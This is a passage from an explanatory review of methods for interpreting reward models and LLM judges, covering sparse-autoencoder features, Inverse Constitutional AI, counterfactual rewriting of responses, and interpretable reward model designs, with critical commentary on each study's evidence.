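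Results varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena the features almost matched the reward model, with 0.700 against 0.716, but on HH-RLHF they scored only 0.587 against 0.789. Most of the gap on HH-RLHF arises before the autoencoder is applied, since a regression on the full embedding differences reached only 0.647. Adding information about how each response relates to its prompt raised this to 0.674. Embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Their results are therefore evidence about advice and opinion, and explaining why a judge prefers one proof to another would need a different method.

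Some Community Alignment annotators had written down why they chose a response. These explanations weren't part of the autoencoder's input. Movva and colleagues asked an LLM whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the four features active in its pair of responses. It found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference shows that many features correspond to things annotators notice. But the test doesn't involve the regression weights. A feature is active when the responses differ on it, and someone explaining a choice will naturally mention a difference. The match rate is therefore better evidence that the features describe the responses well than that they drove the choices. The written explanations may also sound plausible without giving the real reasons for the choices.

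Movva and colleagues also ran what they call a basic "sniff test", in which three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features. To choose these, Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects in each of five datasets and kept those that still predicted choices when combined in one regression. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer, meaning that the researcher would explore the feature further. The ratings support using the method to generate hypotheses, but they can't show that the hypotheses are right.

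### Applying the method to LLM judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the same approach to three LLM judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, again leaving out questions that have a correct answer, and collected each judge's verdict on every pair. A single autoencoder could cover all the data because each LLM judge, unlike the human annotators, was the same across datasets.

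They also compared this autoencoder with four alternatives. One applies PCA to the embedding differences. Another trains a larger autoencoder with 128 features and uses Lasso, a regression that sets weak weights to zero, to select the 32 features that best predict the verdicts. The other two are supervised, meaning they learn their features from the verdicts. Both train a small neural network to predict a judge's choices from the embeddings. One then applies PCA to the 32 numbers the network computes just before its final score, and the other applies an autoencoder to them.

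| Method | Features with a valid description, out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder on differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, then Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, then autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

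The most readable method predicts verdicts only slightly worse than PCA, but much worse than the supervised networks. This is because an autoencoder trained on the differences learns patterns that describe how responses vary, whether or not they affect the judge's verdict, while a supervised network learns whatever predicts the verdict. The supervised network can combine clarity, refusal and a dozen other properties into one number if that improves its predictions, but an LLM then has trouble describing the number in a sentence.

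Wedgwood and colleagues infer from the gap that the relation between embedding differences and verdicts is far from linear. That may be part of the reason, but the supervised network also takes the prompt as input, which the other methods don't use when computing features, so it can account for whether a response suits the question. Some of its advantage could also be artificial. Wedgwood and colleagues describe one split of the data for training the network and another for testing the features, and don't state that the two match. If they differ, the network was trained on some of the test pairs.

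An AUC between 0.61 and 0.66 leaves most of a judge's behaviour unexplained, and even this figure comes from all 32 features, including the 14 without a valid description. Calderon and colleagues' named concepts predicted about four in five verdicts of older LLM judges. The comparison is loose, because that figure measures accuracy and comes from other data, but it suggests that an LLM that reads both responses picks up much information that is lost in the difference between two embeddings. The 18 readable features are useful for finding unexpected preferences, but often none of them explains why a judge reached a particular verdict.

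Judges' bias towards one position also limits how well any feature of the text could predict their choices. Wedgwood and colleagues randomised the order of the responses, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose the second one 61% of the time. The other two judges chose the second response 52% to 53% of the time.

The three judges agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with each other on about 82%. The features help to show where the judges differ from people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less favourable than people to responses that fulfil a potentially sensitive request, by about 4 points of win-rate change, while the other two judges were close to people. For inappropriate or harmful requests, Claude and GPT-5.1 were both about 6 points less favourable than people. Claude was also the only judge to penalise responses that express a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

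Other differences were harder to guess. All three judges preferred responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes to responses that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. People and judges both disliked responses framed around personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy, but judges disliked them more, by at least 7 points. GPT-5.1 differed from people much more in a separate analysis of legal and academic questions than it did here.

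Wedgwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI, its own developer, 12 percentage points more often than people did. Favouritism may be one cause, and the features suggest another. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active. If the OpenAI response was the one that refused, GPT-5.1 may have preferred it because it refused. A quarter is fairly high, since four of 32 features are active per pair and an average feature is therefore active in about an eighth of pairs. A stronger comparison would use how often this particular feature is active in other pairs, which Wedgwood and colleagues did not report.

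### Compressing preferences into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI; Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) also looks for reasons that researchers haven't specified, but uses an LLM to find them. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. ICAI reverses this process by starting from the choices and looking for a short list of principles that would let an LLM reproduce those choices.

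Their algorithm shows an LLM one pair at a time, along with the winner, and asks for principles that could explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response. It groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. An LLM then applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither. The algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few.

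Checking a constitution is hard because LLMs often agree with people anyway, so an LLM that reproduces people's choices after reading the principles might have done so without them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in a sample from AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of choices in new pairs. In a larger run, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles clearly captured something about the data, though a complete reversal is a rather crude preference to detect. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that several constitutions might explain the same choices equally well, and that none shows what the annotators were thinking.

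Principles derived from single pairs can be too specific. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found one for preferring the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the LLM for more general principles and, in one version, showed it three similar pairs at once. This version raised agreement from 71.2% to 76.2% on UltraFeedback pairs with a clear winner, but made almost no difference on harmlessness data from HH-RLHF (60.75% against 60.65%). An irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, reached 56.6% on the same harmlessness data, so most of the apparent success there had little to do with the principles.

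Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict, so the LLM that applies the list has to decide. An LLM's verdicts matched a simple majority vote of the same principles only 73% of the time. Different LLMs also disagreed about which response a given principle favoured in more than a quarter of the cases where both thought it applied. When the same LLM repeated the task, its answers differed in about a fifth of such cases.

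The improved version, ICAI+, drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. It raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 60.7% to 64.6%, close to the 65.5% that an LLM achieved with the same principles. This gain is useful because anyone can check a majority vote. However, ICAI+ didn't make different LLMs noticeably more consistent in applying a principle. The autoencoder method avoids part of this problem because a feature's value and weight are fixed numbers, and only its description is open to interpretation.

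*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit, built on ICAI, for measuring the personality traits that feedback encourages. The researchers found that Chatbot Arena users most strongly favoured structured formatting and longer responses. The toolkit can discover traits automatically, but the main experiments use a list compiled by hand, so that the same traits could be compared across models and datasets. This is difficult with automatic discovery because a feature found in one dataset may have no counterpart in another.

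Asking people to rate individual principles may not be a good way to choose between methods. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares ICAI with GCAI, a method that aims to ground its principles in human reasons and values. Participants who saw the principles one at a time did not significantly prefer those from either method.

Movva and colleagues compared ICAI's principles with their own method's autoencoder features by counting how many help to predict choices. They took the top ten from each method on each of five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of the 50 features had a statistically significant effect, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. ICAI did better on PKU, the safety dataset, where eight principles and four features remained significant in the joint regression.

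The autoencoder tended to find narrower patterns, such as a dislike of luxury recommendations, while ICAI found broader ones, such as answering the question directly. Movva and colleagues conclude that the methods may complement each other, which seems fair because both contributed to the joint regression. They also report that ICAI missed Chatbot Arena users' preference for markdown. This may be because ICAI was limited to ten principles. Findeis and colleagues had found a preference for numbered lists in the same source when they searched 400 candidates. The comparison used the original algorithm, so we don't know how ICAI+ would have done.

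## Explaining by rewriting the responses and scoring them again

Regressions on named concepts or automatically found features show which properties winning responses tend to have, but not whether those properties made them win. A property can get credit for the effect of another that often occurs with it. Researchers who favour rewriting therefore change one property of a response, have the judge score the new version, and check whether the score changes.

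Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, at one point per 100 words. In the available data, detailed answers average 300 words and vague ones 200. A regression that includes detail but not length will estimate that detail adds about one point, enough to raise a response's chance of being preferred to an equally scored one from 50% to 73%. But in an experiment where an editor replaces the generalities in a vague 200-word answer with dates and figures, without changing its length, the score stays at 2.0.

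A researcher who suspected length could have added it to the regression, as Movva and colleagues do. But this only works for properties someone has thought to measure, and it fails when two properties nearly always occur together. If every detailed answer were exactly 100 words longer than every vague one, a preference for detail would fit the data just as well as a preference for length.

Calderon and colleagues and Movva and colleagues both accept that their weights may not be causal. Movva and colleagues reply that a model can learn a feature anyway. This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to train on a dataset, but it is less helpful for someone who already has a reward model and wants to know what it rewards. A model trained on the data in the example could have learned to reward detail, length or a mixture of the two. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities, and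 it is fairly easy to run because a reward model can score any number of edited responses.

### Looking for edits that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues explain one comparison at a time. They give GPT-4o a preset list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two responses. It then edits around those words to make the preferred response worse on that attribute and, separately, to make the rejected response better. This produces 30 edited responses per comparison, and the reward model scores them all.

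An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it does not. In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vague lowered its score but left it ahead of the other response, while rewriting it to encourage cheating put it behind. So the preference depended more on the answer being harmless than on it being helpful, at least for edits of the size GPT-4o made.

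Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They counted how often at least one edit to each response reversed the preference. This happened in 80% of comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 69% from the harmlessness part, and 33% from HelpSteer2. Two simpler ways of editing, one of which had GPT-4o make random changes, never exceeded 26%. Much of that advantage is unsurprising, because the simpler methods weren't designed to reverse the preference.

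The low figure for HelpSteer2 is a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 pairs in which one response was better on every rated aspect, so changing one attribute probably wasn't enough to reverse the preference. They acknowledge that the method can't guarantee a reversal for any given comparison. When it doesn't find one, the user learns only that no single attribute on the list was decisive.

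To get a global explanation, Jiang and colleagues calculate how often the edit for each attribute reverses a preference. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness data. When GPT-4o made preferred responses from that data worse, this model was most sensitive to edits involving harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the attributes correlated only weakly with the other two models' rankings (0.16 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order), which were more similar to each other (0.68). This is encouraging because the method detected a difference the researchers already had reason to expect.

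Reversal rates are harder to compare between models, because a reversal depends on the original gap between the scores as well as on the effect of the edit. In the first section's example, merging the tenant's numbered list into a paragraph lowered response A from 2.1 to 1.0, which put it below response B at 1.3. If B had scored 0.5, the same drop would not have reversed the preference. When Jiang and colleagues improved rejected responses from HelpSteer2, one of their models seemed much more sensitive than the others to every attribute, but it may only have given the two original responses closer scores. The ranking of attributes within one model is more trustworthy, since all the edits start from the same gaps.

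Some edits also raised scores in ways that few people would want. In one comparison, the preferred response avoided a question about betting on dog fights. Its score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. The rejected response's score rose with detailed advice on identifying winning dogs, and one such edit put it above the preferred response. A single example can't show how common such failures are, but Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters.

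Jiang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from another example, in which two reward models preferred a response that protected the owner of a phone number. Five edits reversed the first model's preference, including those for appropriateness and assertiveness. Only the edits for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's preference. They conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. This seems too strong, because the sensitivity edit also reversed the first model's preference, and the first model may have started with a smaller gap between its scores for the two responses.

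### Correcting for what else the rewriter changed

An LLM asked to change one property of a text often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only the sentiment. If the edited version then scores higher, part of the increase may come from the corrected spelling.

They demonstrated the problem by having GPT-4o rewrite responses from HH-RLHF to reverse their sentiment and then rewrite them again to restore it. If GPT-4o had changed nothing else, the final scores should have had the same distribution as the original ones. The distributions differed, so the rewriting had affected the scores in some other way.

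Reber and colleagues solve this by comparing the first rewrite with the second rewrite instead of with the original. Suppose a response contains a worked example and scores 2.0. An LLM removes the example, and the score falls to 1.2. The LLM then puts an example back, and the score rises to 1.7. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. The remaining 0.3 comes from other changes the LLM made, perhaps replacing some lively phrasing with its own. Both rewrites have the LLM's phrasing, so that phrasing doesn't affect the difference between them.

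To write the method down, let R(y) be the score of response y. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. The effect for one response is then:

with the attribute originally: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

without the attribute originally: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average score difference over responses that had the attribute estimates how much their scores would fall without it, while the average over the rest estimates how much theirs would rise with it. These can differ a lot. For instance, removing a warning from a careful response might lower its score more than adding one to a careless response would raise it. Averaging over all responses gives the attribute's average treatment effect, the expected change in score from adding the attribute while holding everything else fixed.

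Reber and colleagues prove that these averages are unbiased if the LLM's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and if those changes change the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the response is like. They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions showing that the method can work, and don't claim that they always hold.

The assumption about direction fails in some important cases. With the reward model that counts only words, an LLM asked to remove detail from a 300-word answer might cut it to 220 words, and bring it back to 300 when asked to restore the detail. The scores would be 3.0, 2.2 and 3.0. Both calculations would give detail an effect of 0.8, even though the scores changed only because of length. To prevent this, the rewriting instruction would have to require the same length. The method removes side effects that occur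 in both directions, such as corrected spelling, but not those that are part of how an LLM adds or removes the attribute.

#### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel. The first rewrite also corrected the typos, so a single rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double rewrite, which compares the two rewritten versions, gives the right answer of zero.

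Across the dataset, too, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages became more wrong as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Another test replaced the reward model with a classifier that rates how positive a review is. Length should have little effect on its ratings. The reviews were selected so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Simple averages wrongly showed a large effect of length. Estimates from single rewrites stayed close to zero but drifted as the correlation grew, while estimates from double rewrites barely changed. These are good tests because the correct answer is known independently of the method. However, typos are an easy case, since GPT-4o corrects them whichever way it is rewriting.

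#### Results for real reward models

For several leading reward models of 2024, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages did, and larger effects of sentiment. One of these models was designed to correct several biases of another, including a preference for length. It improved less on length than simple averages suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

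Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias people report in reward models may mostly be an artefact of simple averages. That may be true of the models and datasets they tested. But Fein and colleagues compared versions of the same answer and found that an older reward model preferred long-winded maths answers, which is hard to explain as an artefact of averages.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, which is cheap enough for routine use. The side effects cancel only on average, so the method gives global explanations rather than local ones, and its result for a single response can be very inaccurate. Someone must also name the attribute in advance and write an instruction for it. Asking for a "more helpful" response will produce different rewrites from asking for a more helpful one with additional relevant information, so the two instructions will measure somewhat different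 attributes.

### Training a model to propose the behaviours

Jiang and colleagues' 15 attributes are broad, and their method needs a new set of rewrites for every comparison. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems by training a small language model to explain a particular reward model. The small model reads a prompt and two responses and proposes specific behaviours that may explain why one response scored higher, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it". An editor must be able to add or remove each behaviour with a small change to the response.

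In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs, and the small model learns to imitate them. The small model can then produce explanations that sound right, but nobody has checked them against the reward model.

The second stage uses another 4,000 pairs. The small model proposes several behaviours for each pair, and an LLM checks that each behaviour is clear in the winner and absent or much weaker in the loser, quoting short phrases as evidence. Guided by these phrases, GPT-5.4-mini adds the behaviour to the losing response and removes it from the winning one. It is instructed to leave everything else unchanged, including mistakes. A proposal succeeds if the addition raises the loser's score and the removal lowers the winner's. He and colleagues then apply direct preference optimisation, using the successful proposals as preferred outputs and an equal number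 of the others as rejected outputs.

One of their examples shows why this can be useful. A user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The winning response works through the problem step by step and gets 24, and the losing response just says 4. Both are wrong, but the reward model gave the winner 4.8 and the loser 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation, one of the proposed behaviours, took 3.6 points off the winner, putting it well below the loser. Adding such an explanation to the loser raised its score by 1.3 points. For this pair, the reward model seems to have rewarded the appearance of working through the problem rather than a correct answer.

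#### How often the proposals succeed

He and colleagues tested the method on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three proposals per pair. The table gives the percentage of proposals that succeeded in both directions. The trained explainer in the table is the version based on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the proposals | FsfairX 8B | Skywork V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral 7B |
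| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues' preset attributes | 21.05% | 23.10% | 19.22% |
| GPT-4o | 35.57% | 35.00% | 38.11% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only to imitate GPT-4o | 32.33% | 27.14% | 37.96% |
| Qwen3-4B, also trained on the test results | 48.44% | 41.43% | 42.86% |

Training on the results of the edits clearly helps. A fairly small model does better than the model it learned from, and on RM-Mistral the advantage held up over three training runs. A different editing model, GPT-5-mini, made the edits for this evaluation, so the explainer can't have succeeded just by learning the quirks of GPT-5.4-mini. However, the two editing models come from the same developer and may share some quirks.

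The absolute numbers are less impressive, because even a tiny change in the expected direction counts as a success. He and colleagues don't give a chance baseline. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, and the two edits were independent, 25% of irrelevant proposals would succeed in both directions. On FsfairX, GPT-4o would then be about 11 points above chance and the trained explainer about 23.

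The true chance level could be higher or lower than 25%. Some proposals are never scored, because the behaviour doesn't distinguish the two responses or the editing model finds no suitable small edit. The published percentages are consistent with a total of about 900 proposals, so He and colleagues probably counted these cases as failures. That would lower the chance level, and may explain why the preset attributes fall below 25%. But the edits themselves could raise it, because a clumsy cut will often lower the score of a good response and a competent addition will often raise the score of a poor one, whatever the behaviour is. Random edits would have given a proper baseline, but He and colleagues used theirs only to compare their quality with that of the targeted edits.

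The criterion for success is also so easy to meet that a successful proposal may explain very little. In an example about classifying animals as predators or prey, the winner led by 3.7 points. All three proposed behaviours succeeded, but adding them one at a time to the loser raised its score by only 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues' criterion has the opposite problem, because it would count all three additions as semifactuals, even the one that closes a third of the gap. Reporting the size of each change would be more informative than either criterion.

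The trained explainer's main practical advantage is that it can propose behaviours for a new pair without any rewrites. But more than half of its proposals fail the test even in the best case, and a user can't tell which ones without rewriting the responses and scoring them again. It therefore saves the most work for someone who wants a rough picture of many verdicts, since anyone who needs to rely on the explanation of a single verdict still has to test it.

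For global explanations, He and colleagues group the proposals from many pairs. With 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, this produced 15 general tendencies, including a preference for plain, upfront answers without digressions and a preference for answers that add background beyond the immediate question. Both may well be real, since different questions call for different answers. But the list doesn't include weights or the conditions under which each tendency applies. Calderon and colleagues' domain-specific weights are designed to provide that information.

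### Edits that change more than one thing

All these methods rely on a language model to make the edits, so the success of an explanation depends on the quality of those edits. He et al. had two LLMs grade the edits for 50 pairs, and the average grades were above 9 out of 10. One grader, GPT-5-mini, was grading its own edits, but the other gave similar grades.

Their published examples are less reassuring. In one, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the losing response gives a muddled answer that mentions cattle having wings. The editing model was supposed to make the response answer directly before giving context, so it added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose by 2.7 points, but the edit also supplied the clear, correct answer that the response had lacked, so the increase may have little to do with directness.

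In another example, the behaviour is inviting the user to say what type of wave they mean. The losing response ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the editing model replaced this question with the invitation. This raised the score by 2.5 points, whereas removing a similar invitation from the winning response lowered its score by only 0.3. The most likely reason for the difference is that the first edit also removed the irrelevant question.

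He and colleagues compare each edited response with the original instead of using Reber and colleagues' double rewrite. Testing in both directions gives some of the same protection. If editing by itself adds 0.3 points to any response, an irrelevant addition will appear to work, but the matching removal will raise the winner's score instead of lowering it, so the proposal will fail. The protection is weaker when the side effects differ by direction, such as when an addition also repairs a bad answer and a removal also damages a good one. Training the explainer on the test results could make this worse, because it learns to propose whatever passes, including behaviours that an LLM can't add without improving something else.

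Edits can also produce text that the reward model would rarely see otherwise. If someone cuts the warning from a legal answer that later refers to it, the score may drop because the answer is now incoherent rather than because the warning is missing. Jiang and colleagues ask for well-formed sentences for this reason, and He and colleagues let the editing model change more than the quoted phrases when coherence requires it. However, the more the editor repairs, the harder it is to keep the two versions different in only one respect.

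Even a perfect editor can't change some properties of a response without changing others. Making a wrong answer correct changes what it claims, and usually the reasoning as well. Adding detail to an answer without making it longer means removing something else, perhaps repetition or a friendly opening, so the measured effect of detail depends on what the editor removed. Researchers can still measure the effect of a particular kind of edit, as long as they describe that edit and don't present the result as the effect of detail in general.

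## Explaining from inside the reward model

When a researcher has an LLM rewrite a response to test one property, the LLM often changes other properties too. A researcher who has a copy of the reward model can instead leave the text alone and change a number in the reward model's computation.

A reward model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word), and a final step turns the last token's activations into a score. Methods that use only responses and verdicts describe how a judge behaves, but different computations could produce the same behaviour. Some researchers therefore want to base the explanation on the computation itself. Some of them inspect a reward model after training, and others build one whose score is easy to break down.

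### Finding features in a trained reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early attempt with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of six layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. For the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps, they estimated how much removing each feature would change the score. Because these estimates were approximate, they then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual change.

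One feature was active when a response said "I don't know". Removing it raised a preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, since the feature wasn't active there. Some other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, and others raised it for thanking someone or telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong." Riggs and Brinkmann checked these findings by writing new responses. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably.

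The features explained only part of these effects. Removing the five most important web-address features didn't close the gap between answers with and without a web address. Features for film titles and famous people didn't lead to any new responses that changed the score as expected. The autoencoders also worked worse on later layers, which are closer to the final score.

It is also unclear whether the autoencoders were necessary. A reader of the post counted web addresses in the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained one, against 199 in which only the preferred response did, which suggests the same bias. When another reader asked about simpler methods like this, the post's author argued that features also reveal what else an edit has changed. For instance, someone who shortens a response may also remove its final full stop, and the reward model may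 react to that. This is a good argument for using features alongside rewriting, but it doesn't show that features find more biases than counting does.

### Using safety features to change the training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through each model.

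For each feature, they added up its activation over all the preferred responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated a contrast score:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature's totals are h⁺ = 300 and h⁻ = 100, and C is 100, its contrast score is 200/500, or 0.4. A positive score means the feature is more active in preferred responses.

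Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-4o examples of the features with the largest positive or negative contrasts and had it rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features with the top rating. They gave each preference pair a safety score, which is high when the preferred response has more of the positive features and fewer of the negative ones than the rejected response.

To test the features, they swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows how the 1-billion-parameter model then scored on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

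| Flipped labels | Safety | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random 5% of pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% selected from GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| 5% selected from gaps in reward score | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% with the highest SAFER scores | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping the pairs SAFER selected lowered the safety result the most and did not lower the chat result. Flipping only 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, was enough to lower the safety result to 83.1.

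Shi and colleagues also tried to improve the data by removing the pairs with the lowest safety scores. Removing 4% raised the safety result from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. These gains are much less convincing than the damage, because flipping a random 0.5% of labels, which shouldn't help, also raised the smaller model's result, to 93.2. Differences of about a point may therefore be chance.

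The flipping experiment is good evidence that the features identify pairs that teach a reward model about safety, but weaker evidence about why the original reward model gave its scores, because the results come from new models trained on different data. A program that recognised safe text could have selected similar pairs without any connection to the original reward model. GPT-4o-mini's poor result counts somewhat against this possibility, but GPT-4o-mini is only one small LLM.

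Shi and colleagues ran a more direct test, which they call preliminary. They chose a feature that GPT-4o associated with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence, and multiplied its activation by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. On average, the preferred responses' scores rose by 1.04 in the safety pairs and by 0.02 in the chat pairs. This shows that the feature can affect the score. The chat result is less informative, since multiplying an inactive feature by five still gives zero.

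### Scoring every possible one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studies the scores of ten open reward models rather than their activations. It uses each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes about 128,000 to 256,000 scores per model, which is practical for someone with a copy of the model. Because the scores cover the whole vocabulary, nobody has to guess in advance which answers will be interesting.

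The ten rankings were all positively correlated, but they differed a lot. Two models from the same developer put "LOVE" and "freedom" first, but one gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code. Models with similar ranks on RewardBench tended to rank tokens similarly. Models built from the same language model were also slightly more alike than their RewardBench ranks would predict, so some of a reward model's preferences probably come from the language model it started as.

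The most worrying result is how low some words for groups of people scored. One model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, and another put "blacks" near the bottom, close to "killers". Most nouns are strange answers to the question, so a moderately low score would have meant little, but these words scored far below the average token. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected or unsafe training examples, which seems plausible, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

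Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher. When they asked for the best thing ever, the effect appeared in all ten models, but in only two once they controlled for whether words were positive or negative. When they asked for the worst thing ever, it appeared in seven models before this correction and eight after. The evidence for a general preference for common words is therefore mixed.

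When the question changed from "best" to "worst", many tokens scored badly both times and a few, such as "depends", scored well both times, so a model's ranking didn't simply reverse. This is reasonable, because the models score how good an answer is, and "depends" is a passable answer to either question. A word's low score therefore doesn't directly measure how a model values the thing the word names. Ordinary responses are much longer than one token, so the rankings are better for finding suspicious associations than for explaining why a particular legal answer was preferred.

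### Reward models built to show their reasons

Some researchers would rather design a reward model that people can understand than interpret one afterwards. In one early design, the model predicts several named scores, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combines them in a weighted sum. The best-known example is ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that such a model needs training data in which people have rated every response on every dimension, which costs more to collect than simple choices. They also point out that the individual scores remain opaque. A user can see that a response won on helpfulness, but not why it scored as helpful. If annotators gave longer answers higher helpfulness ratings, the helpfulness score may partly measure length.

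Zhang and colleagues' alternative, SARM, needs only ordinary preference pairs. They first train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using general text. They then discard the later layers and attach a single weight to each feature. Finally, they train the remaining layers and the weights on 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the part of the autoencoder that computes the features fixed. The score is the sum of each feature's activation multiplied by its weight:

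r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

With three invented features, SARM could arrive at the first section's scores for the tenant's numbered list (A) and the reassuring paragraph (B) as follows:

| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Contribution to A | Activation in B | Contribution to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List formatting | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caution about local rules | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
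| Support for the user | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Total score | | | 2.1 | | 1.3 |

A's lead of 0.8 consists of 1.1 from the list and 0.1 from the caution, minus 0.4 because B is more supportive. Without the list's contribution, A would score 1.0 and lose. This calculation doesn't require editing either response. It is also exact, whereas Calderon and colleagues' concept weights belong to a separate model that only approximates the judge.

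Real scores are harder to read. In the smallest SARM model, up to 144 of roughly 49,000 features can contribute to a single score, so the explanation is short only if a few of them account for most of the score. The breakdown also covers only the last step of the computation. It shows that list formatting added 1.1 points, but not how half a language model's layers produced that feature's activation of 2.0.

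#### Accuracy compared with ordinary reward models

Making the score readable doesn't seem to reduce its accuracy much. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the largest SARM model scored 73.6 with 4.3 billion parameters. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 72.5 with 27 billion, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. The two smaller SARM models scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the other open reward models, though the smallest of those other models had 7.5 billion parameters.

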